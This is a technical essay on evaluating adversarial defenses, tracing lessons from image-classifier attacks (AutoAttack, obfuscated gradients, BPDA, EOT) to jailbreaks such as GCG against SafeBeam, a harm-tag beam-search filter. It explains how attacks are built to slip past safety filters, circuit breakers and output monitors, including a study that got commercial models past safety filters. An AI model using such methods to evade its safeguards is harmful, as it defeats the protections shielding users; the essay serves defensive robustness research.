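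Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defenses would pass every check, and point out that some of the strongest known defenses do not. The checks mainly catch attacks that are not working properly. A researcher still has to study a new defense to work out which attack objective would defeat it.

### AutoAttack and the limits of a standard suite

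Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get misleading results. They blamed the need to retune attacks for every defense, and built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it.

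The variety matters because each attack fails badly against some defense. PGD with the standard loss left one defense with 89% robust accuracy, while PGD with the other loss reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein ran the suite with the same settings on 49 models without random components and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

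A defense can look much stronger under AutoAttack than under an attack tailored to it. Xiao and colleagues (2020) proposed a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the output jump and the gradients become useless. They claimed a robust accuracy of about 50%. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues saw that the jumps would average out, so they estimated the overall slope from 20,000 slightly different copies of the image at each step and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

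AutoAttack also can't directly test a defense that detects and rejects inputs, because its attacks look for a wrong label and don't account for rejection. GCG has the same limitation against a decoding-level defense that cuts off answers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Once a suite of attacks becomes standard, researchers can also tailor defenses to it, even unintentionally. The public leaderboard RobustBench accounts for this. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it listed both the AutoAttack result and the best known result for each of more than 120 models.

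### What survived

The main survivor is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. For a model f with weights θ, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst alteration δ within the limit, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. Madry and colleagues published the best-known version, with a robust accuracy of 47.04% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this only to 44.04%. The most robust models in Croce and Hein's survey all used some form of adversarial training.

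Even so, adversarial training gave only partial protection. The best CIFAR-10 model in the survey made errors on about 10% of ordinary images and 40% of images attacked by changing each pixel by at most 3%. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee protection against larger changes or different kinds of change. This is a serious obstacle to using the same approach against jailbreaks, because an attacker can completely reword a harmful request.

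A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no alteration within the limit changes the label, whatever attack anyone invents later. On MNIST, Croce and Hein tested a model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. But such proofs cover only the images that the developer checked, and they tend to work only for small alterations or networks designed for the purpose. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that certified defenses still had not matched the robustness of adversarial training.

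The underlying problem persists in much larger models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on publicly available CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and sent the altered images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tried to make the systems misidentify people or accept images that a safety filter should reject. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models, although the researchers had no access to the models' weights and used a technique from 2016. The study did not test adversarial training, and it's unclear what protections the companies used, but any they had did not work very well.

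### How much the record proves

Attackers who knew the defense weakened all 24 defenses counted here, which are defensive distillation, ten detectors and thirteen conference defenses. This count excludes the 2018 study of nine defenses. If the 24 were a random sample, one could be 95% confident that such attackers would weaken at least 88% of similar defenses.

The attacked defenses are not a random sample, because researchers choose which ones to attack. They may pick defenses that look weak, and an attack that fails is less likely to become a paper. Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, so many defenses may never have been attacked by outside researchers.

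Still, it would be hard to attribute both results to a choice of easy targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear, so they did not pick defenses for looking weak. Tramèr and colleagues chose peer-reviewed defenses that illustrated different ideas, and they reported on every defense they had initially selected.

The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. In Croce and Hein's broader sample, nearly every paper had overstated its robustness, but scores fell by no more than 10 percentage points for 36 of the 49 models. Many of these models used adversarial training. A tailored attack might have lowered some of the scores further. A new defense's reported robustness is therefore probably too high, but there is much less reason to assume that the defense is worthless.

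The type of test matters when most new defenses are weak. Suppose that one new defense in five is strong, and that strong defenses pass every test. If nine in ten weak defenses also pass a generic attack, passing it raises the chance that a defense is strong from 20% to only 22%. If only one in ten weak defenses passes a careful attack tailored to it, passing raises the chance to 71%. The inputs are guesses, but defensive distillation did pass a generic attack that defeated it after a few small changes.

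All of these defenses were for image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust every pixel smoothly, except one of the thirteen, which protected a speech recognition system. Text is harder to search by gradient, which could make weak attacks on language models even more common, and the attacker has far more freedom in what to write. The twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked are a closer comparison for decoding-level defenses, though they are also a selected sample.

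## Obfuscated gradients and their counterpart in text generation

Defensive distillation stopped the first attacks against it because the gradients they relied on had shrunk to zero, but adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many other defenses had the same flaw, which they named obfuscated gradients. A partly similar problem can occur when researchers run GCG against a decoding-level defense.

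### How a gradient guides an attack

An attacker can use the gradient to estimate how a small alteration δ will change the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta$$

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose moving any one of them to its limit in the right direction raises the loss by 0.01. An attacker who has the gradient knows the right direction for every number and can raise the loss by about 31. If the attacker has to guess the directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the loss typically moves by only about 0.55, with equal chances of rising or falling.

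Hiding the gradient can reduce a strong attack to guesswork, but Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that it does not make the network more robust.

Backpropagation computes gradients by running the network forward to get the loss, then working backward through every operation and multiplying the derivatives together. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can spoil this calculation, and a remedy for each.

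### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A defense shatters gradients when it includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding (Buckman et al., 2018) replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Just past 0.70, a digit jumps from 0 to 1, and the derivative does not exist there.

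The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces the operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. JPEG compression, for example, barely changes an image, so the attacker can treat its output as equal to its input and use a derivative of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp. The encoding's inventors had measured 50% robust accuracy with their own attack, and BPDA reduced it to zero. Using the ramp in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective, because the attacker was then measuring the loss of a different model.

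Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices for each input. Xie and colleagues (2018) resized every image by a random amount and padded it at random, so a gradient computed for one draw could mislead on the next. An attacker can average over the draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_j(x))$$

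where each t_j is one random transformation drawn from the set T that the defense uses. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible, and their strongest test left 32.8% accuracy. With averaging, accuracy fell to zero, even when the attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Against a different defense, which switched off random neurons, ten draws per step were enough.

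Averaging becomes harder as the number of random choices grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 defense called Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies several of 25 image transformations in random order. Choosing just five gives more than six million possible sequences. The defense kept much of its accuracy against attacks that averaged 10 or 40 draws, and the textbook ranks it among the best as of 2023. That ranking seems generous, since 40 draws may be too few to give a usable average.

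Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense repeats a computation many times, feeding each result into the next. The derivatives of the repetitions multiply, which can make the gradient too small or too large for an attacker to use. After 100 repetitions, the product is about 10^−30 if each derivative is 0.5 and about 10^30 if each is 2.

Here the attacker uses a change of variables. Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) has a clean-up step, g, that searches for the output of an image generator that most resembles the input x. It then classifies that output instead of x. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g doesn't change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z instead of x, which removes the long computation in g from the gradient.

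Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. These examples would have defeated a perfect clean-up step, but the actual step was imperfect and altered them too, so the attack failed for a reason that had little to do with robustness. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

### Nine defenses from one conference

The study covered nine defenses from ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, all within the threat models that the original papers set.

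| Defense | Gradient problem | Robust accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues: thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues: compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues: detecting unusual distances to neighboring examples | Shattered | 5% |
| Dhillon and colleagues: switching off random neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
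| Xie and colleagues: random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| Song and colleagues: cleaning the image with a generative model | Vanishing | 9% |
| Samangouei and colleagues: Defense-GAN | Vanishing | 55% |
| Madry and colleagues: adversarial training | None found | 47% |
| Na and colleagues: a variant of adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the datasets and limits on alteration differ. Na and colleagues had themselves reported a figure close to their 15% after running a strong attack. Ma and colleagues' detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples made by an attacker who ignored it, so no tailored attack was needed. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended the detector as a defense.

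Obfuscation can also make a good defense worse. Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. The BPDA attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. Their training used an attack that the encoding weakened, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

### Warning signs, and a defense that passed them

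Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect the attack instead of trusting the defense.

1. An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
3. An attack with no limit on alteration succeeds less than 100% of the time.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
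5. A looser limit on alteration does not raise the success rate.

Buckman and colleagues' own results showed the second sign. Their combined defense had an accuracy of 67% on images that fooled a different, adversarially trained model, but 80% under their white-box attack.

Later researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound, though Athalye and colleagues had never said this. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which shows none of the five signs. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights, in amounts that the network learns during training. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, PGD left an adversarially trained network with 50.9% accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it, so the noise seemed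 to help. But when the attack averaged over 25 noise draws at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, about six points below that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, and warn that even this may miss some cases.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated this kind of checking in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, using six measurements taken while an attack runs. One detects a bug in many popular attack tools, which return the last image they tried even if an earlier one fooled the classifier. The measurements detect only known kinds of failure, and Pintor and colleagues say that finding none does not rule out a stronger attack.

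*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a more demanding test. Zimmermann and his co-authors alter the defended classifier so that every image has an adversarial example within the limit, then run the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support any claim about the real defense. The attacks used to evaluate eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two.

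### What GCG's objective leaves out

GCG minimizes a single quantity, which Zou and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x)$$

where x is the request with its suffix and y* is a short affirmative opening. The probability comes straight from the model. The formula has no term for how the decoding method picks tokens, or for anything that filters them.

Safe beam search, as *Safety Pretraining* defines it, computes the probability that the next token of each candidate text is the harm tag, then discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, so the last two are discarded. If an attacker alters the request so that 0.30 falls to 0.10, the same two are still discarded. The third candidate survives only if its probability drops below 0.05, and the change is then abrupt. A monitor that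 stops the output above some threshold behaves the same way. An attacker who tried to backpropagate through either step would get a shattered gradient.

GCG's gradient is a reasonable guide to an unprotected model, but it does not account for the defense. An attack that leaves out part of the defense is optimized against a stand-in, so its results may work on the stand-in but not on the target. Pintor and colleagues call this a transfer failure. If GCG fails against the defended system in this way, there may still be working jailbreaks that its objective did not favor. This is an inference from the published algorithms, not a measured result for safe beam search. But generic GCG did fail against JBShield, a defense that reads a model's internal states, before researchers built an objective that took the defense into account.

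All three remedies for obfuscated gradients have rough equivalents in text. The simplest is to use a smooth stand-in for the discard. The discard is a hard step, but it depends on the tag probability, an ordinary model output that changes smoothly with the model's internal values. An attacker with the weights could use that probability instead, much as BPDA replaces a jump with a ramp.

Averaging matters when the system samples its answers. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced GCG's fixed opening with the expected harmfulness of the model's answers, as scored by a judge R:

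$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

The attack collects up to four answers at each step, including a random sample and the greedy answer. It then makes the more harmful answers more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. Against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 2% of behaviors with its usual objective and 50% with the new one. Geisler and colleagues left the rest of the search unchanged, so the objective accounts for the difference. Anyone who had run only the standard attack would have concluded that the defense was nearly unbreakable.

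Circuit breakers work through training, so the result does not directly measure a decoding-level defense. But the formula suggests how an attack could handle one, because it needs only the judge's score, not its gradient. In principle, the score could be set to zero whenever a filter cut the answer off. Safe beam search as published makes no random choices, so an attacker would have no randomness to average over.

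Text generation also has a counterpart to the long chain of computations, because a model feeds each token it generates back in as input. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) points out that an attack aimed directly at the harmfulness of a long answer would have to backpropagate through one run of the network for every token. The paper's attack instead targets only the first few words, as GCG does, which takes a single run. It therefore ignores everything after the opening, while safe beam search, in the tests by Sam and colleagues, filtered candidates for up to 256 tokens.

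### Where the analogy breaks down

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but cannot move a word 1% of the way toward another word. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. Zou and colleagues take the 256 most promising replacements for each token in the suffix, pick 512 swaps at random from these lists, compute the exact loss for each, and keep the best. Even with a poor gradient, GCG can still use the exact losses to identify which swaps helped, whereas PGD relies on the gradient alone to choose its next step.

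The shortlist is not very good even on undefended models. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while searching for text that strongly activates particular internal features. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, although more of the very large improvements were at the top. BEAST, a search that uses no gradients, beat GCG on 44% of 486 features. These were not jailbreaks, and the gradient might be more informative when the target is an affirmative opening. But *GlitchMiner* (2024), which concerns tokens that make models malfunction, likewise says that GCG relies on large batches to make up for inaccurate gradients. GCG also varies from run to run. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports repeating the attack ten times on each model because it sometimes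 failed to converge.

A weak search can make a model look robust even when no defense is present. Zou and colleagues ran GCG and an older method, AutoPrompt, on Llama 2-7B with the same objective, number of steps and batch size. AutoPrompt got the model to produce 3% of the harmful strings, while GCG got it to produce 57%. The main difference between the methods is that AutoPrompt chooses in advance which token to replace at each step, while GCG considers replacing any of them.

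*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* shows the same thing with test cases known to have a solution. The paper used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an early open model, produce a rare token, then gave the two leading text attacks of the time the same task. The attacks succeeded in only 11.1% and 3.1% of cases, and in 30.6% and 9.5% when they had ten times as many tokens to work with. By contrast, gradient attacks on the pixels of images given to chatbots made every chatbot tested produce toxic text every time. One of these was built on Vicuna, a language model that the text attacks had broken at most 8% of the time.

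A system that returns only text gives an attacker no gradients, with or without a defense, so a defense cannot obfuscate them in the 2018 sense. Attackers must learn from the replies, or work on an open model and hope that the result transfers. Nasr and colleagues found that people did this better than automated search. Obfuscated gradients matter mainly for white-box tests, which are also the tests that developers would most like to cite as evidence of strength.

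### The warning signs as checks on a language-model defense

The right-hand column below adapts the 2018 list. No one has validated the adaptation on decoding-level defenses the way Popovic and colleagues tested the original list on noise injection.

| Sign for an image classifier | Check for a language-model defense |
|---|---|
| One step beats many | Try the suffixes from every stage of the search on the defended system; success should not fall as the search goes on |
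| Black-box beats white-box | Compare GCG with PAIR and a random search, with the defense on and off |
| Unlimited alteration falls short of 100% | Weaken the defense in stages until it does nothing; success should return to the undefended rate |
| Random sampling finds what the attack missed | With the defense on, try random suffixes and, if the system samples, ask for many answers to the plain request |
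| Looser limits do not help | Allow longer suffixes, more steps and more restarts; success should rise |

The first check also guards against the bug that Pintor and colleagues found in image attacks. GCG returns the last suffix in its search, but the suffix most likely to pass a filter may have appeared at step 80 and disappeared by step 500, since nothing in the objective preserves it.

The second check needs a comparison with the defense switched off. On images, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is strong evidence of hidden gradients. On text, it may only mean that GCG happened to perform poorly, and a gap that appears when the defense is switched on is more worrying. Each attack also needs the same opportunity to adapt to the defended system. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which evaluates safety training, prepares GCG suffixes for 398 behaviors and applies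 them as a transfer attack, while BEAST, PAIR and a random search are run from scratch against each model. If GCG did worst in such a comparison, the most likely explanation would be that its suffixes were not optimized against the model under attack. The paper acknowledges that its random search, which ran once per behavior, gives only a lower bound on what a larger budget would achieve.

The third sign has no exact equivalent in text generation. An attacker can already change a chatbot prompt without limit, yet there may be requests for which no wording works. Running the attack with the defense switched off can show that it works on the bare model, but not that it can overcome the defense.

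Planting a solution would test that directly. Zimmermann and his co-authors use two versions of this test for defenses that include a detector. The attack must find a planted example that escapes the detector in one version and a planted example that triggers it in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass either version by luck, but passing both indicates that it takes the detector into account.

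A researcher could do the same for a decoding-level defense with harmless text. They would use brute force to find two prompts that make the model produce the same rare phrase, one that triggers the monitor and one that doesn't, and then test whether the attack can find prompts of both kinds. GCG with its standard objective would probably find at most one kind.

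## Beam search steered by a learned harm tag

SafeBeam relies on the probability of the harm tag, so the model first has to learn what the tag means. Maini and colleagues teach the model this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text.

### Teaching the model the tag

They first rate the training text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated a sample, and two cheaper classifiers rated the rest. Each passage gets the higher of the two classifiers' ratings. Using the higher rating misses less harmful text but flags more harmless text, so the model will learn to expect the tag in some harmless passages.

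A program then inserts the tag into each unsafe passage, with a 5% chance before every word except the first. A 200-word unsafe passage gets about ten tags, and safe passages get none. Maini and colleagues compared rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest ASR.

The model learns the tag like any other token, by predicting it. If it learned perfectly, it would expect a tag 5% of the time in text that was certain to be harmful and almost never in text that was certain to be safe. In between, the probability would be

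$$h(y) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful}\mid y)$$

where y is the text so far and h(y) is the probability that the tag comes next. The tag probability would then be the model's own estimate that the text is harmful, divided by twenty. Real models only approximate this, and later training can change the scale. When Maini and colleagues train the model to follow instructions, they include some tagged harmful answers so that it keeps the association.

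They also changed the training text in ways unrelated to the tag. Another model rewrote the milder harmful passages as educational material and turned the worst ones into moral lessons or dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. These changes can make the model safer with any decoding method, so their effect has to be separated from SafeBeam's.

### How SafeBeam chooses a continuation

Let f(v | y) be the probability that the model gives to token v after text y, and let τ be the harm tag. Each candidate text also has a score s, the logarithm of its total probability so far. SafeBeam starts from the request alone, with a score of 0, and repeats four steps:

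1. Extend each text y with each of its N most probable next tokens v, to form the candidate set C_t.
2. Update the score of each candidate and look one token ahead to find its tag probability:

$$s(y\circ v) = s(y) + \log f(v\mid y), \qquad h(y\circ v) = f(\tau\mid y\circ v)$$

3. Discard the half of C_t with the highest h, leaving the set F_t.
4. Keep the k texts in F_t with the highest s:

$$B_t = \text{top-}k_{\,y\,\in\,F_t}\; s(y)$$

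Here y∘v means text y followed by token v. After the last step, SafeBeam returns the text with the highest score. It uses the tag probability only to filter candidates in step 3, and then favors the likelier of the remaining texts even if another is safer.

How much computation the lookahead needs depends on N, though Maini and colleagues call it lightweight. If k and N are both 10, the model has to process 100 candidates at each step to find their tag probabilities. Ordinary beam search would process only the ten texts it had kept.

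Step 3 ranks the candidates without an absolute cutoff. Suppose, hypothetically, that SafeBeam keeps two of four candidates.

| Candidate | Tag probability, first request | Result | Tag probability, second request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Kept | 0.55 | Kept |
| B | 0.05 | Kept | 0.60 | Kept |
| C | 0.60 | Discarded | 0.80 | Discarded |
| D | 0.70 | Discarded | 0.90 | Discarded |

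On the first request, the filter keeps the two safe candidates and discards the two risky ones. On the second, all four are risky, and the filter still keeps two. A tag probability of 0.60 eliminates a candidate on the first request but not on the second. Real tag probabilities would probably be much smaller, since the tag appears before only one word in twenty even in harmful text, but dividing every number in the table by twenty would not change the results.

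SafeBeam as published can therefore refuse only when a refusal is already among the candidates. On a harmless request, it still discards half of the candidates at every step, even if every candidate's tag probability is close to zero, and may discard the best wording.

Ranking does have one advantage over a cutoff. In the training data, a harmful passage has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of running for 100 words without a tag. For a model that had learned this pattern, a long untagged answer would be evidence of safe text, so the tag probability would tend to fall as the answer grew, even if the content stayed just as harmful. A cutoff that worked after ten words might be useless after a hundred. SafeBeam compares texts of the same length, so the fall affects all of them. This is an inference from how the program inserts the tags, assuming an ideal learner, rather than a measurement.

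The published algorithm also doesn't exclude the tag from the N tokens in step 1. The training data never has two tags in a row, so the model should be very unlikely to produce a second tag right after the first. A text ending in the tag could therefore pass the filter, unless the operator adds an output short-circuit, as Sam and colleagues do.

### Separating the data from the decoder

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and tested them at three stages. After pretraining, they gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. They tested the models again after training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They tested them a third time after finetuning them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless finetuning can undo safety training.

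| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After finetuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

*Safety Pretraining* compares the standard base model's ASR of 44% with 11% for "our safety-pretrained model", but the lower figure includes the effect of SafeBeam, as does the abstract's headline drop from 38.8% to 8.4%. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining cut the base model's ASR by about a third, from 44.1% to 28.8%. Adding SafeBeam cut the remaining ASR by about 60%. After the mathematics finetuning, the two reductions were 41% and 64%. In percentage points, safety pretraining and SafeBeam contributed about equally.

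Even this split may overstate the decoder's effect. The 23.0% in the table is also the final ASR in a separate experiment that added the data changes one at a time, without the tag. There, training only on the safest text gave an ASR of 43.8%, worse than the 38.8% for unfiltered text. Adding rewritten passages reduced it to 33.6%, then adding refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 23.0%. If the table's middle column describes this untagged model, the drop from 23.0% to 8.3% combines the effects of training on tags and using SafeBeam. Running the tagged model with ordinary decoding would separate them.

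A similar problem affects the evidence that the tag must be taught early. Maini and colleagues also trained a model that learned the tag only during instruction training, much as other researchers have done with red flag tokens. After the mathematics finetuning, its ASR was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that learned the tag in pretraining. But the model with the late tag also had standard pretraining, without the rewritten passages, refusals and lessons. In the other comparison, those changes alone lowered the ASR by about 16 points, so the timing of the tag probably explains much less than the full 22-point gap.

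The claim that safety pretraining resists harmless finetuning also needs qualifying. Maini and colleagues describe the rise in ASR after finetuning as marginal, but finetuning brought the standard model's ASR back to 88% of its level before any safety training, and the SafeBeam model's back to 72%. The SafeBeam model's ASR was much lower after finetuning mainly because it was already much lower before.

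None of these tests included a jailbreak. The instruction-trained models received plain harmful requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and two similar lists, so the "attack success rate" is how often the models complied with those requests. After safety training, even the standard model complied only 1.6% of the time, which left almost no room for SafeBeam to improve. These results suggest that the tag carries information about harm, but they don't show how well SafeBeam would work against someone trying to get around it.

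The first paper also reports no helpfulness results for its decoder, SafeBeam. Its two helpfulness checks compare only training data. Safety pretraining did not increase refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and average accuracy on nine general tests was 42.9%, compared with 42.8% with pretraining on unfiltered text.

### When to introduce the tag

Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested when in pretraining to introduce the tags and the other safety data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, beginning with only safe text, and added this data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. They ran SafeBeam with ten beams for 256 tokens. For comparison, they used ordinary top-k sampling with k = 10, and averaged the results over five samples.

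On plain harmful requests, SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the start of training, whether the model was a base model, instruction-trained or finetuned on mathematics. Ordinary sampling was generally safest when the safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of the training tokens. A plausible explanation is that SafeBeam depends on how well the model has learned the tag, which improves with longer exposure.

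They found some support for this in the models' internal values. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful passages from safe ones using the values in a model's final layer. The probe did best on models that had seen tags from the start, but the differences were small, and its AUC was roughly 0.8 on every model. An AUC of 0.8 means that the probe rates a random harmful passage as riskier than a random safe one about four times in five.

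The tag probability comes from the same final layer, so SafeBeam may also misjudge a fair number of texts. The tag could do better than the probe, which learned from only 1,000 passages. But SafeBeam has to rank candidates that all answer the same request and often share most of their words, which is harder than comparing two random passages.

Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam on harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Starting the tags earlier slightly increased over-refusal, which included answers cut short by the harm tag, but made the answers that did comply more helpful. They suggest that a model that has learned the tag better leaves SafeBeam with better candidates after filtering. The increase in over-refusal looks modest on these requests, but they are nowhere near the boundary of what a model should answer, and requests that sound harmful but aren't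 would be a harder test.

### What the GCG test optimized

Sam and colleagues then attacked the models with GCG, a stronger test than any in the first paper. In the main text, they say only that they optimized suffixes on each model to increase compliance with harmful requests. In the appendix, they add that the search targeted the single word "Sure", ran for 500 steps, and shortlisted 256 replacement tokens at a time. Neither description includes the harm tag or the beam filter in the objective. As described, this was a generic optimization attack, so the test measures how well jailbreaks built without regard to the filter get through it.

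"Sure" is also a weak target because a model can write it and then refuse or change the subject. The original version of GCG targeted a longer opening that commits the model to the harmful task. With a one-word target, SafeBeam has a good chance of finding a harmless continuation even after the attack has achieved its objective.

With SafeBeam, the models that first saw harm tags after 20% or 60% of pretraining were significantly more robust to GCG than the model that saw them from the start, although the order was reversed on plain requests. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference to GCG's success.

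Chance is one possible reason for the reversal. GCG's results vary from run to run, so the outcome may depend on the particular suffixes it found. Repeating the decoding can't show how much, because SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same input, but several independent GCG runs per model could. If the reversal is real, it is a serious warning about static tests. A developer who chose a training schedule from SafeBeam's scores on plain requests would have picked the one that did worse under attack, even though the attack wasn't aimed at the defense.

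### The case for the defense: two goals at once

An attacker who knows about SafeBeam has a harder task than one who faces the model alone. The request has to make a harmful answer likely, and it also has to get that answer past the filter at every step. For a harmful answer whose first t tokens are y_{1:t}, survival requires

$$h(y_{1:t}) \le m_t \quad\text{and}\quad s(y_{1:t}) \ge c_t \qquad\text{for every step } t$$

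where m_t is the median tag probability among the candidates and c_t is the lowest score that earns one of the k places. At the end, the answer also needs the highest score of all.

These goals conflict if the tag tracks harm well. The model computes the tag probability from the same internal values it uses to write the answer, so a request that makes those values look harmless may also stop the model from writing anything useful to the attacker. The filter is also applied many times. If it had an independent 1% chance of removing a harmful text at each step, the text would survive 256 steps only about 8% of the time. In practice, the steps aren't independent and a close variant can replace a removed text, so the real protection would be weaker.

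Work on text-to-image models offers a little evidence for such a conflict. *SafeGuider* (2025) proposes a defense that checks the model's internal representation of a prompt, and tests it with an attack that tries to produce a harmful image and evade the check at the same time. The paper reports a low success rate and attributes it to the conflict between the two goals. However, the designers were testing their own defense, and the low success rate could also mean that their attack handled the trade-off badly.

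Results on image classifiers give less reason for optimism. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks also had to fool a classifier and evade a detector at the same time, and for one detector this required only slightly larger changes to the image. Forcing an attack to meet two goals protects a system only to the extent that meeting one prevents meeting the other. SafeBeam's protection therefore depends on whether the model can write harmful text without predicting the tag.

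Harmful answers can probably get past the filter in some areas. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their training targets toxicity and harm broadly, and that specific dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks would likely need additional work. A dangerous technical answer can read much like a textbook, without the hostility or abuse found in much harmful web text. The filter would then have little basis for ranking another candidate above it.

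The ranking rule also makes the attacker's second goal easier to reach. Because m_t is the median of the available candidates, the attacker doesn't have to bring the tag probability below any fixed level. If a request leaves the model with only harmful continuations, as in the second half of the illustration, some of them will pass despite high tag probabilities. Beam search adds to this risk because its candidates often share a long opening. Once every candidate has started to comply, the filter can't go back to a refusal it might have kept twenty tokens earlier.

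### What a defense-aware test would have to measure

SafeBeam makes sense as a defense only when an operator runs the model and the attacker can only send requests, because anyone who runs the model themselves can switch SafeBeam off. The research group's model page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, offers the weights of one of these models for download, so a test should assume that the attacker could work out tag probabilities on their own computer before sending any requests.

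It should then compare GCG with its usual objective to an attack that accounts for the tag and the ranking, running each on the same harmful requests with SafeBeam on and off. The two attacks need equal budgets, and the score should come from the final answer SafeBeam returns, since a high probability of "Sure" or a low tag probability is only a means of getting a harmful answer. *SafeGuider* scored its attack in a similar way, counting only prompts that both evaded the check and produced a harmful image.

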